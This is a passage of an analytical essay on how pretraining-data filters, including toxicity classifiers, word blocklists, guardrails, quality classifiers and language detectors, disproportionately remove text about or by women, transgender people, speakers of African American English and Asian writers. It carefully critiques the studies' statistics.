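P(toxic given "gay") = P("gay" given toxic) × P(toxic) / P("gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 = 0.58

More than half of the comments containing "gay" were therefore toxic, so a classifier based only on that word would usually be right to label them toxic. The same calculation gives the last column of this table, where the values are approximate because the published percentages are rounded.

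| Word | Share of toxic comments | Share of all comments | Toxic share of comments with the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| lesbian | 0.10% | 0.04% | 24% |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% |
| islam | 0.10% | 0.08% | 12% |
| white | 0.90% | 0.70% | 12% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | 9% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

This can happen even if the raters label every comment correctly. People often use "gay" as an insult, and the classifier needs plenty of harmless examples to learn that the word isn't always one. It had very few such examples for some groups. "Muslim" appeared in only about 130 comments, about 25 of them toxic.

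Slides hosted by the conference organizer Data Council describe the same project and list the scores of some harmless sentences. An announcement that the Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today scored 0.82, and a definition of the word "Muslim" scored 0.46. A filter with a threshold of 0.8 would remove only the first, while a threshold of 0.4 would remove both. According to *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), the choice of threshold can drastically change how biased a classifier appears, so the paper proposes measures that don't depend on one.

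Dixon and colleagues tried to fix the problem by adding 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the affected words harmlessly. They matched the passages to the comments by length, because toxic comments tend to be short. Then they tested the classifier on 77,000 artificial sentences, half of them toxic, made by inserting different identity words into the same templates. The chance that a random toxic sentence outscored a random harmless one rose from 95.2% to 96.0%, and performance on ordinary comments barely changed. Adding random Wikipedia passages didn't help. The fix worked, though the improvement on this measure was small. It also only covers words someone has thought to check, since Dixon and colleagues wrote their list of 51 identity terms by hand.

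### Dialect and the people who label tweets

Adding harmless examples helps if the labels are right, but with African American English, the labels are part of the problem. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) showed this in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, using two collections of tweets that researchers often train hate speech detectors on. They estimated each tweet's dialect with the same model that Dodge and colleagues later applied to C4. The more a tweet resembled African American English, the more likely raters were to have labeled it offensive or abusive, with correlations of 0.42 and 0.35.

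A classifier trained on the first collection learned this pattern. Among tweets that raters had labeled harmless or hateful rather than offensive, it classified 46.3% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in White-aligned English. It also classified 7.9% of the offensive or hateful tweets in White-aligned English as harmless, compared with 1.1% of those in African American English. Used as a filter, it would have removed a lot of harmless Black writing while letting through a larger share of the abuse in White-aligned English.

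The 46.3% probably rests on a small number of tweets. The collection came from searching Twitter for terms in a hate speech database, so raters marked 83% of the tweets as offensive or hateful, leaving few harmless ones to test on.

As with C4, the dialect model may label tweets as African American English partly because they contain swear words. Sap and colleagues partly addressed this by using 5.4 million tweets from people who had reported their own race in a survey. The classifier gave tweets by Black users an average 20.0% probability of being offensive, against 13.5% for white users. When they used the dialect model to sort a different set of tweets, the figures were 38.7% and 18.5%. The gap is therefore smaller without the dialect model but still there, as we should expect if many Black users tweet mostly in other styles. This comparison assumes that the two groups' tweets are equally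 offensive on average, which is hard to check.

Toxicity classifiers make some errors that closely resemble the blocklist's. Perspective, Jigsaw's public toxicity-scoring tool, gave "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%, though the two sentences can mean the same thing in African American English. "Ass" is also on C4's blocklist. Perspective evidently didn't use the rest of the sentence to detect that nobody was being insulted, though a classifier can in principle do this.

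Sap and colleagues then ran an experiment in which three sets of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, rated 1,351 tweets. One set saw only the tweet, another also saw its likely dialect, and a third was told to think about the author's likely race. For tweets in African American English, workers judged that the tweet could offend someone in 42.5% of ratings in the first set, 33.1% in the second and 30.1% in the third.

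So some of the "offensive" labels come from raters who don't know, or don't consider, who is speaking. But raters still answered "yes" about 30% of the time after the reminder about race, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. Three-quarters of the raters were white, and ratings from Black raters might have been quite different.

The problem extended beyond these two collections. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of tweets, and every one showed the same bias. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained a classifier to detect abuse while discouraging it from using signs of African American English. This substantially reduced its false alarms on that dialect with little loss of accuracy. Developers have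 therefore known since 2020 that they can reduce this bias, but they don't necessarily do so when filtering a corpus.

### Dolma's dialect check

Dolma's developers checked their toxicity filter for dialect bias, which is unusual. *Dolma* (2024), the paper on the corpus of that name, describes two small, fast classifiers trained on comments released by Jigsaw, one to detect hate and the other obscenity. The obscenity classifier targets toxic comments on sexual topics, not sexual content in general, so in principle it should keep the sex education pages that C4's blocklist deletes. The filter also removes individual sentences rather than whole pages.

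The developers tried two thresholds. The filters removed 5.5% to 7.3% of the content at 0.4 and 29.1% to 34.9% at 0.0004. Models trained on the more strictly filtered text generally did better on standard tests, but the developers chose 0.4 because they needed the text. A team with more text to start with would have had good reason to choose the stricter filter, and *Dolma* says that future versions will be stricter. Any bias in the classifier could then affect several times as much text.

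The developers checked for dialect bias by running the classifier on comments from Reddit forums devoted to particular countries. The share of comments marked as toxic differed by less than 5% between any two countries' forums at every threshold. The developers conclude that the classifier has little or no bias. They call the forums a crude proxy for dialect, since the check assumes that most commenters live in the forum's country and write in its variety of English. It also assumes that every forum has about the same amount of real abuse.

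The test is also too lenient. If the 5% means percentage points, as it appears to, a classifier that flagged 5% of one country's comments and 9% of another's would pass, though the second country would lose almost twice the share of its comments. The test also doesn't measure how the classifier treats minorities within each country. The developers didn't report a result for African American English, the dialect on which earlier classifiers had done worst.

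They could easily have run that test, because their evaluation of language models already used balanced sets of tweets in African American and White-aligned English to measure prediction error. *How AI Fails* (2025) tests a toxicity model on 10,000 tweets in each of two dialects, drawn from a similar public collection. Tweets differ from web pages, but they would have been a more direct test than Reddit forums for different countries.

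### What developers say about their filters

Most developers disclose much less than this. In the survey of 55 technical reports mentioned earlier, which they published in March 2026, Stranisci and Hardmeier sort the methods into eight types:

- using only trusted sources, such as Wikipedia and books (BERT);
- starting from chosen pages, such as those that Reddit users link to and upvote (GPT-3);
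- quality classifiers (GPT-3, Gopher);
- toxicity classifiers (Qwen, Gemma, Yi-Lightning and OLMo, the models trained on Dolma);
- word lists and other rules (T5, Falcon, Gemma);
- lists of banned websites (Falcon);
- human reviewers or contributors (BLOOM, LaMDA, Phi-3.5);
- an internal safety policy, usually with few details (Gemini, Llama 3).

They describe a wave of careful documentation around 2021, then growing vagueness as developers shifted their attention to post-training. In Gemma's report, for example, Google says only that it used "both heuristics and model-based classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality content". Outsiders can't check such a filter for bias without knowing which words or classifier it used.

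The survey lists GPT-4 among the models with no stated method, but *Dolma* reports, citing OpenAI's documents on GPT-4, that the company used word lists and its own classifiers to remove material such as erotic content. The newest models in the survey are from about 2024, so it doesn't show what the leading companies do now.

### Seven filters on the same pages

Stranisci and Hardmeier also compared seven filters directly. They took five samples of about 103,000 English pages each from Common Crawl's August 2024 scrape and found the people named in them. They then looked up each person's gender and origin in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. Their "post-colonial" category covers people from formerly colonised countries and some minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. An average sample contained 128,025 mentions of people, of which only 21.5% were of women.

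The two word lists were C4's blocklist and a list of slurs and related phrases based on Hatebase, an online database of hate speech. The three toxicity classifiers were Perspective, Dolma's hate classifier and an open-source program called profanity-check. The researchers trained the two quality classifiers themselves, one to recognise text like Wikipedia's and the other text like that in OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The table shows the percentage of mentions that each filter removed.

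| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Quality (Wikipedia) | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
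| Quality (OpenWebText) | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The toxicity classifiers look less fair than the blocklist if we compare removal rates for women and men, but fairer if we count the mentions of women removed. The blocklist removed mentions of Western women at 1.8 times the rate for Western men, compared with 3 times for Dolma's classifier and more than 4 times for profanity-check. But these two classifiers removed less than 1% of any group's mentions, so they removed far fewer mentions of women than the blocklist did.

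Perspective removed mentions of all four groups at almost the same rate, but it removed hardly any. For post-colonial women, it removed about six mentions per sample. Stranisci and Hardmeier counted text as toxic only if Perspective scored it at 0.8 or more, and a lower threshold might have revealed a gap between the groups.

The word lists and toxicity classifiers generally removed women at a higher rate than men, but not always. The Hatebase list removed post-colonial men more often than Western women, and Perspective removed post-colonial men and women equally often. The paper's summary, which says the filters always remove women at a higher rate, is therefore slightly too strong.

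The results for origin are even less consistent. C4's blocklist removed Western people more often than post-colonial people of the same gender, while the Hatebase list did the opposite. The words that triggered each list help explain the difference. The five most frequent for C4's list were "dick", "sex", "porn", "ass" and "nude". For the Hatebase list, they included "slave", "blacks" and "of white", which probably catch many sentences about the history of slavery.

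The Hatebase list's top five also includes "married to", which isn't hateful. Every sentence in this test names somebody, so many of the matches for "dick" were presumably men called Dick. If so, those matches inflate the blocklist's rate for men, and its gender gap for sexual words is wider than the table suggests.

Even so, neither type of filter changes women's share of the mentions much compared with the original shortage of women. Based on the removal rates and the original counts, the blocklist would lower their share from 21.5% to 21.2%, and Dolma's classifier would lower it to 21.4%. The blocklist could have had a larger effect on C4 itself, because C4's developers deleted whole pages, while this test counted only sentences.

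The men in removed sentences had much the same occupations as men in the whole sample, but the women did not. Among Western women in removed sentences, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which wasn't in the top five before filtering. Among post-colonial women, models were unusually common. Stranisci and Hardmeier acknowledge that removing such text isn't necessarily bad. If the extra sentences that filters remove about women come mostly from pornographic sites, removing them could make the portrayal of women less sexual while slightly reducing their share of the text. The study didn't measure how the remaining sentences portray women, so we can't tell how far this happened.

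The three toxicity classifiers also differ in what they flag as toxic. Perspective flagged only 459 sentences, and profanity-check flagged 90% of those too. But profanity-check flagged 35.8% of the 2,649 sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged. We may therefore learn little about one classifier from a result for another, even if both are said to detect the same thing.

The people in this test were all notable enough to appear in Wikidata, which overrepresents men and Westerners. A filter might treat a page about "Muslim women" or an unknown Nigerian blogger differently from a page about a famous actress. The study also did not test how filters treat text written by members of a group.

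### The harmful sentences that quality filters kept

The two quality classifiers removed men more often than women, which might look like a way to correct the balance. The OpenWebText version would raise women's share of the mentions from 21.5% to 24.7%, a bigger change than any of the word lists or toxicity classifiers produced. But it is also poor at removing harmful text. It kept 55% of all sentences and 69.3% of those that the word lists or toxicity classifiers had flagged as harmful. So:

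harmful share after / harmful share before = 0.693 / 0.55 = 1.26

The harmful share of the text rose by about a quarter. If 4% of the sentences were harmful before filtering, 5% were harmful afterwards.

The Wikipedia version kept 85% of all sentences. It kept 90.5% of the harmful ones according to a table in the published paper, or 93.5% according to the text, so their share rose by either 6% or 10%.

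"Harmful" here includes every sentence that a word list flagged, even ones about Dick Cheney or who was married to whom. The rise may therefore partly reflect a preference for biographies and informal writing rather than abuse. OpenWebText consists of pages that Reddit users liked, so a classifier trained on it might well let swearing through. The result shows that developers can't rely on a quality filter to remove toxic text, though it may not hold for newer quality classifiers.

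### Transgender people and women in a 2026 audit

Looking up famous people reveals little about groups with few famous members. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (June 2026), Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues looked up words for gender identities and nationalities as well as named people, again using pages from the August 2024 scrape. They tested C4's blocklist, the Hatebase list, Dolma's classifier and HateBERT, a version of BERT trained further on posts from banned Reddit communities.

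They also tested three guardrails, which are models that screen a chatbot's prompts and answers for unsafe content. Guardrails aren't pretraining filters, but they are much larger than Dolma's classifier and should handle context better. The table shows how often each system flagged sentences that mention each group.

| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
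| Hatebase list | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Dolma's classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Llama Guard (Meta) | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

Stranisci and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that all the filters and guardrails over-flag marginalised groups. Among the four filters, only C4's blocklist shows a large gap on either comparison. The Hatebase list flagged transgender mentions less often than cisgender ones, probably because it contains few slurs aimed at transgender people. Dolma's classifier shows small gaps in opposite directions on the two comparisons, and HateBERT flagged almost nothing.

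These rates come from a set of 72,659 sentences that, according to the paper, at least one of the four filters had already flagged, so the blocklist's removal rate of three-quarters for transgender people doesn't apply to everything written about them. In the earlier test on ordinary pages, the same blocklist removed only 2% to 4% of mentions.

Comparing groups using only the sentences that at least one filter flagged can be misleading. Suppose there are 10,000 sentences about each of two groups, and the blocklist flags 200 in each. The other filters flag another 200 sentences about the first group and 50 about the second. Among flagged sentences, the blocklist caught 50% of those about the first group and 80% of those about the second, even though it flagged 2% of all sentences about each group.

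The same problem can hide a real difference between groups. In the earlier study, Dolma's classifier removed famous women at two to three times the rate for men, but its rates for men and women are nearly equal in this one. Both results could be right. If sentences about women were twice as likely to end up in the flagged set, equal rates within the set would mean the classifier flagged women twice as often overall.

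The four filters' rates for men add up to only 77%. If every sentence in the set had been flagged by at least one filter, they would add up to at least 100%, so at least 23% of the men's sentences must have got into the set in some other way. The paper also reports 257,210 unflagged sentences, but its combined total of 308,308 is 21,561 fewer than the two sets should contain, perhaps because some sentences are in both. These discrepancies are a reason not to put much weight on the exact percentages.

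The higher rate for women under C4's blocklist is still credible because the earlier study found a similar gap without this selection problem. There is no such confirmation for transgender people, but a gap is plausible because Dodge and colleagues found that the blocklist disproportionately removes text about gay and bisexual people.

The guardrails flagged transgender mentions 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as cisgender ones, which suggests that larger models don't automatically solve the problem. But guardrails also flag sexual content, and most of the transgender mentions in the set contain a word from C4's mainly sexual list, so the gap may come from that content instead. Comparing only sentences with similar sexual content would show whether mentioning the group itself raises the flagging rate.

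### The 99.3% rate for Central America

The audit's most extreme figure is for Central America. C4's blocklist flagged 99.3% of sentences mentioning people from the region, and Qwen3Guard flagged 98.7%. Dolma's classifier flagged only 8.1%, and the Hatebase list 0.2%.

Stranisci and colleagues don't report how many sentences this involves, only that each region in the main analysis had at least 50 and that all seventeen regions together had 9,975. The Hatebase figure implies a higher minimum. One sentence in 400 would be 0.25%, so a rate that rounds to 0.2% requires more than 400 sentences.

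A few hundred sentences would be enough if they came from many different websites. But they could come from a few pornographic sites that repeat the same phrases, which would explain why a sexual word list and a guardrail both flagged nearly all of them. The margins of error wouldn't reflect this repetition because they are calculated as if every sentence were independent. Even if the sentences are varied, the 99.3% only shows which filter flagged them, so we can't use it as the share of all text about Central Americans that the filter would remove.

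### Would people remove the same sentences?

A filter can flag one group more often without making more mistakes about it. To find out how often the systems were wrong, Stranisci and colleagues had two linguistics students, a man and a woman, decide whether to remove each of 500 sentences. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that the filters had flagged and 91.3% of those that the guardrails had flagged. They would have kept, for example, a medical sentence about scraping a wart to examine it, which Dolma's classifier had flagged.

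These percentages are probably too high to apply to flagged text in general. The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed, and such sentences are more likely to be borderline. They also asked the students to weigh the harm of keeping a sentence against the harm of removing it, so the students could decide that a rude sentence should be kept.

The two students gave the same answer 85% of the time, but most of their answers were "keep", so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.46, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Advertisements for sex work show why agreement was not higher. The students wanted to remove 41 sentences because the sentences presented sex workers as commodities, and to keep 22 because removing them would make sex workers less visible.

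Stranisci and colleagues report what share of flagged sentences the students would keep for each system, but not for each group. If the students would have kept 95% of the flagged sentences about transgender people and 80% of those about cisgender people, the filters would be making more mistakes about transgender people. If the two figures were equal, the extra flags might only reflect what the pages about transgender people contain.

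## Whose writing do quality classifiers and language detectors keep?

Quality classifiers give higher scores to text that resembles encyclopedias, news or textbooks, and lower scores to school newspapers from rural and less educated areas. A strict classifier removed nearly everything that a dialect detector had labelled African American English, though much of the text with that label isn't in the dialect. Language detectors, which developers use to pick out English pages, give lower scores to English pages from Asia than to those from elsewhere. Some results are favourable to minority groups. For example, a model trained on educational text got better at predicting encyclopedia articles about Islam.

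### Two ways to score quality

Some quality classifiers measure how much a page resembles chosen reference text. For GPT-3, OpenAI collected Wikipedia articles, books and web pages that Reddit users had upvoted, then trained a simple classifier to tell them apart from random Common Crawl pages. A page's score is the estimated probability that it came from the reference text. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt this filter from OpenAI's description, and their version correctly classified 91.7% of the held-out test text.

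A page can score badly on such a test without being badly written. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, give the score that a perfect classifier would assign to a page x:

score(x) = R(x) / [R(x) + W(x)]

Here R(x) is how common such pages are in the reference text, and W(x) is how common they are on the ordinary web. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) reports that a dialect detector labels about 0.03% of the Reddit-linked pages as African American English, compared with 0.11% of C4 before its blocklist is applied. A classifier that used only this label would give African American English a score of 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.11), or about 0.2, and nearly all other text a score of about 0.5, entirely because of whose writing gets linked to on Reddit.

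Other classifiers rate how useful a page is. The best documented was used to build FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of a 15-trillion-token web corpus called FineWeb. According to *The FineWeb Datasets*, the developers had Meta's Llama 3 rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for their value in teaching schoolchildren. A page got its third point if it was coherent and introduced ideas from the school curriculum.

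Running a large model on the whole corpus would have cost too much, so the developers trained a small classifier to imitate its ratings. They kept only the pages that this classifier rated 3 or higher, which left 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of the original.

Neither quality classifiers nor language detectors check whether text is harmful. Gururangan and colleagues ran their rebuilt quality filter on about 9,900 articles from reliable news outlets and 7,700 from unreliable ones, and found no significant difference between the two groups' scores. An article claiming that Germany was starving unvaccinated people scored 0.93 out of 1. A fluent attack on Muslims could presumably score as high. This may be one reason the quality classifiers that Stranisci and Hardmeier tested raised the share of harmful text.

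### School newspapers

To find out whose writing the GPT-3 filter favours, Gururangan and colleagues collected 910,000 articles published between 2010 and 2019 in the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. These articles are similar texts by people from different backgrounds. For the 968 schools that had the necessary records, they compared the filter's average score for each school with local census data.

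The table shows how the average score, on a scale of 0 to 100, changes with each characteristic when the others stay the same.

| Difference between two schools | Difference in score |
|---|---|
| County is entirely rural, not entirely urban | −6.9 |
| All local adults have a degree, not none | +5.9 |
| Local homes are worth twice as much | +1.0 |
| School has twice as many students | +0.6 |
| School is public, not private | +1.5 |

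Each effect is modest, but they add up. Suppose one school is in an entirely urban county, in an area where 60% of adults have degrees and the median home costs $800,000. Another is in an entirely rural county, in an area where those figures are 20% and $100,000. The first school's newspaper would score about 12 points higher, which is a large difference given that a typical school scores around 30 by the same formula.

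The formula explains only 14% of the variation between schools, and it can't fully separate the effects of factors that occur together. When Gururangan and colleagues added the Republican share of the 2016 vote, that share had a strong negative effect, and the effects of rural location and home values were no longer significant. They think wealth and geography are more plausible influences on students' writing than their parents' politics. That seems right, but the data aren't enough to establish it.

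They also added each school's racial make-up to the calculation. The shares of Black and Hispanic students made no significant difference, while a larger share of Asian students was associated with higher scores. This is some evidence against a direct racial bias, at least for school journalism, which is probably mostly in standard English. But the calculation compares schools in areas with similar education and home values, and a filter doesn't adjust for those differences. If Black students more often attend schools in poorer areas with fewer graduates, the filter could still remove more of their writing.

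### Topic matters more than skill

The GPT-3 filter's score seems to depend mainly on a text's topic. Among 10,000 opinion pieces from the school newspapers, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher than those about food. Each doubling in length added 9 points, while using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5.

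Gururangan and colleagues found an even clearer pattern in 12,100 essays from an English exam for non-native speakers. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate averaged 74 on the filter's scale, compared with 5 for essays on whether to travel in a guided group. The filter's scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with human examiners' grades.

This could explain part of the gap between schools, because the comparison didn't control for topic. Perhaps urban newspapers carry more national politics and rural ones more announcements. In that case, the filter would still be more likely to leave out rural students' writing, but because of its topics rather than its style.

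Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, found similar effects of topic on a much larger scale. They collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, where the owners describe themselves. They extracted the owners' interests, occupations and locations from these pages, then ran six quality filters and four language detectors on another page from each site.

If a developer used a classifier modelled on GPT-3's to remove the lowest-scoring tenth of pages, 33% of the pages by home inspectors and 24% of those by estate agents would be removed. If the developer kept only the highest-scoring tenth, 38% of the pages by news correspondents would remain.

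The occupations the classifier favoured depended on its reference text. It favoured game developers and data scientists when the reference text was only pages popular on Reddit, and sopranos and conductors when it was Wikipedia.

Pages by people in less prestigious occupations tended to get lower quality scores, though the relationship was weak. Nearly all the filters favoured individuals over organisations, even among sites on the same topic. Lucy and colleagues had expected the opposite, because organisations can afford editors. So the filters don't consistently favour the more powerful party.

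Lucy and colleagues chose not to study race or gender, because few "about" pages state them and guessing risks mistakes. Some of their results still hint at gender differences. The Wikipedia classifier put about 20% of pages by people who call themselves "momma" or "mama" in its lowest tenth, twice the average rate, but a language detector put 29% of pages by people who call themselves "mummy" in its highest tenth. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that their quality classifiers removed mentions of men more often than mentions of women, but that finding concerns text about women, while the pages in Lucy and colleagues' results are mostly by women. The evidence on gender is too mixed to show an overall direction.

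The clearest result for religion is that the language detector fastText favoured pages by Christians. It put 32% of pages by self-described Christians in its highest-scoring tenth, along with 31% of those by Catholics and by missionaries. This is probably because sermons and testimonies consist of ordinary English sentences, while online shops are full of product names. No rabbis or imams appear among the five most favoured and five least favoured roles for each filter, so we can't tell whether Jewish and Muslim pages share the advantage.

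### English pages from Asia

A page about an Indian wedding hall may be in good English and still contain dozens of words that a language detector doesn't recognize as English. Lucy and colleagues found that several filters gave low scores to pages from Asia. One detector, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe.

The gap was smaller for the hand-written rules that DeepMind used for its Gopher models. These rules removed 31% of pages from Eastern Asia, 30% from Southern Asia, and 29% from Northern Africa and Western Asia, compared with 26% from Northern Europe.

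Asian sites score low partly because of their topics. About 29% of the Eastern Asian sites are in a group about industrial equipment, which the filters score low wherever the sites come from. But after Lucy and colleagues controlled for topic and length, Asia still had the lowest scores of any continent on all four language detectors.

Detectors had marked the examined paragraphs as not English for two reasons. Some paragraphs were English but contained the names of local people, places or products. Others were in another language, because the page mixed languages or repeated its text in translation. A detector that scores such a page as a whole can reject its English text too. Scoring each paragraph separately would save much of that English, but it wouldn't help the English paragraphs rejected because of names.

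How much English a language detector removes depends on the score the developer requires. Meta required a fastText score of 50% for its first Llama model, while C4 includes only pages that scored at least 99% on a different detector. Lucy and colleagues studied only pages that scored above 50% on fastText, so their data lacks any English that fastText rejected. Their results probably understate the losses for varieties that differ most from American and British English.

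These errors probably affect religious groups too, although the study didn't measure this. Nearly all Hindus and most Muslims live in Asia. If filters remove more English pages from there, they probably remove some of the limited English text that Hindus and Muslims write about themselves. A country's wealth made no significant difference to its scores, so this isn't simply a bias against poor countries.

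### African American English in open corpora

Deas and colleagues took the dialect detector that Dodge and colleagues had used on C4 and ran it on a dozen open corpora. The table shows six of the results.

| Corpus | Documents labelled African American English |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 (little filtering) | 0.18% |
| C4 without its blocklist | 0.11% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| DCLM-Baseline (quality classifier) | 0.01% |
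| FineWeb-Edu (educational classifier) | 0.0009% |

Most of these corpora differ in several ways, so the table can't show which step removed the dialect. Comparing FineWeb with FineWeb-Edu is better, because developers made FineWeb-Edu by filtering FineWeb with the educational classifier. The dialect's share fell by a factor of about 31 between the two.

By Deas and colleagues' document counts, the classifier kept about 4% of all documents but only 0.12% of those labelled African American English. The two counts may come from different releases, so these percentages are rough, but the 31-fold fall doesn't depend on them.

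An audit of removal rates would have missed this almost completely. If the classifier removed 96% of all documents and 99.9% of those in the dialect, the PMI between dialect and removal is only about 0.05, which looks harmless. A removal rate can't exceed 100%, so when a filter removes nearly everything, the gap between two groups' removal rates must be small. For strict filters, it is better to compare the share of each group's text that remains.

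### Much of the labelled text isn't in the dialect

The fall looks less alarming because many of the documents labelled as African American English don't seem to be in the dialect. Three native speakers with backgrounds in linguistics judged 1,054 texts from C4 that the detector had given this label. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts to which the detector gave a probability of 50% to 60%, but in only 23% of those to which it gave more than 90%.

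The detector was wrong more often when it was more confident. Many of the mislabelled pages were lists of search terms or of artists such as Lil Wayne. Others were in other language varieties, including Hawaiian Creole.

Of the texts in the finished C4 where the speakers did find features of the dialect, they thought 51% were probably not by native speakers. Most of those didn't seem to be written by humans, and some were companies' social media posts imitating the dialect to sell things. When the results are weighted by how common each probability range is in C4, only about a fifth of the documents that the detector gave a probability of at least 50% seem to be real African American English by native speakers.

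This also affects the C4 results described earlier, which use the same detector. The 42% removal rate for African American English partly reflects the removal of song lyrics and lists of rappers. The dialect's true share of C4 could be lower than 0.07%, or higher if the detector also misses a lot of genuine text.

Deas and colleagues also asked the speakers whether each text could reinforce stereotypes. The speakers agreed with one another no more often than chance would predict, so their answers are weak evidence. The share of texts they judged could reinforce stereotypes was lower with C4's blocklist than without it, and was 24.5% in the finished C4.

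The blocklist also changed how common some of the dialect's grammatical features were. In the version of the corpus made without the blocklist, the most common feature was leaving out "is" or "are", as in "he running". That feature was far less common in the finished corpus. Deas and colleagues suggest that filtering may therefore affect some speakers, such as Southern or working-class ones, more than others.

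### Sixteen filters and one dialect

The next experiment compared how 16 filters score the two dialects. The filters were a language detector, a toxicity classifier and 14 quality filters, including the one behind FineWeb-Edu. Deas and colleagues took 235,490 pages from RedPajama-v2 that the dialect detector had labelled African American English with a probability of at least 80%, and an equal number labelled White-aligned English. Thirteen of the 16 gave the African American English pages lower scores on average.

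This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Speakers of the dialect judged that only about 30% of C4 texts with such high probabilities contain any of its features. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, most of the text labelled African American English in this test is something else, such as lists of search terms, which a good filter should score low. The White-aligned pages were also about 50% longer, and longer texts often score higher. Two of the three exceptions were classifiers trained to recognise text like Wikipedia's, which is odd because one might expect those to give informal writing the lowest scores.

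A second test avoided the labelling problem by using transcripts of conversations between speakers of the dialect, along with hip hop lyrics and tweets. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the conversations higher than both the lyrics and the tweets. That suggests the filters respond to slang, spelling and layout more than to the dialect's grammar. But the test had no matching transcripts from white speakers, so it can't show whether the filters treat the two dialects equally.

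A more convincing test would compare scores for the same content written by people in both dialects. Topic, length and spam couldn't explain any difference. Counting how many texts fall below the thresholds developers use would also be useful, since Deas and colleagues report only average scores.

The 2026 audit by Stranisci and colleagues doesn't help with this, because it didn't test any quality classifiers.

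### What a model loses and gains from educational text

The FineWeb developers trained two models with 1.7 billion parameters, one on FineWeb and the other on FineWeb-Edu, for 350 billion tokens each, and measured how well they predicted many kinds of text. They report perplexity. The last column of this table gives the change in loss, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the two perplexities.

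| Text | FineWeb | FineWeb-Edu | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets in African American English | 247 | 575 | +0.85 |
| Tweets in White-aligned English | 99 | 192 | +0.67 |
| Ordinary web pages | 14.5 | 18.3 | +0.23 |
| Reddit | 23.8 | 29.9 | +0.23 |
| Wikipedia on religion | 12.6 | 11.3 | −0.11 |
| Wikipedia on Allah | 14.1 | 10.8 | −0.26 |

Filtering with the educational classifier made the model worse at predicting all tweets, and somewhat worse still at those in African American English. Perplexity more than doubled on African American English and nearly doubled on White-aligned English. Loss rose by 0.85 and 0.67 respectively, a difference of about 0.18. A model inferred the dialect of the tweets, so some may be mislabelled.

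This comparison avoids the main weakness of the corpus counts because it measures performance on a separate set of tweets, regardless of what the labelled web pages contained. But tweets are an extreme case, and the gap could be much smaller on longer, more carefully written text in the dialect.

By contrast, the model trained on FineWeb-Edu was better at predicting Wikipedia's articles on religion and on Allah. These articles include text about a religious minority in the English-speaking world, but they are written in the formal style that the classifier favours, so they are weak evidence of how well the model would predict a Muslim teenager's blog. The same filter can therefore make a model better at predicting text about one group and worse at predicting informal text by another.

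The classifier seems to have removed informal writing in general, with no special effect on misogyny. The developers tested text from nine online communities in the "manosphere", a set of forums hostile to feminism. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu was worse at predicting text from all nine, but the loss rose by only 0.13 to 0.28, about as much as for Reddit and ordinary web pages.

### Did educational filtering weaken stereotypes?

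*The FineWeb Datasets* includes one of the few comparisons of stereotypes before and after quality filtering. The researchers sampled about 10 billion tokens from each corpus and looked for words that were unusually characteristic of documents containing "man", "woman" or the name of a religious group.

In FineWeb, the words associated with "woman" include "love", "dating" and "family". In FineWeb-Edu, they include "pregnancy", "cancer", "mother", "children" and "family". "Man" is associated with words such as "god", "police" and "good" in FineWeb. In FineWeb-Edu, it is associated with "god" and, more weakly, with "war", "great" and "king".

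The researchers conclude that the associations in FineWeb-Edu have less to do with intimacy and more to do with health and history. That is an improvement over text from dating sites, but linking women with motherhood and men with war and kings is still a traditional stereotype. The stereotype may even be stronger in FineWeb-Edu than in FineWeb, but we can't tell because the paper gives association scores only for FineWeb.

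The paper also lists no religious associations for FineWeb-Edu. Its general statement about intimacy suggests that filtering weakened the link between "dating" and most religious labels, which had been strongest for "Jewish". The paper doesn't measure whether filtering changed how often groups appear near words like "terrorist" or "greedy".

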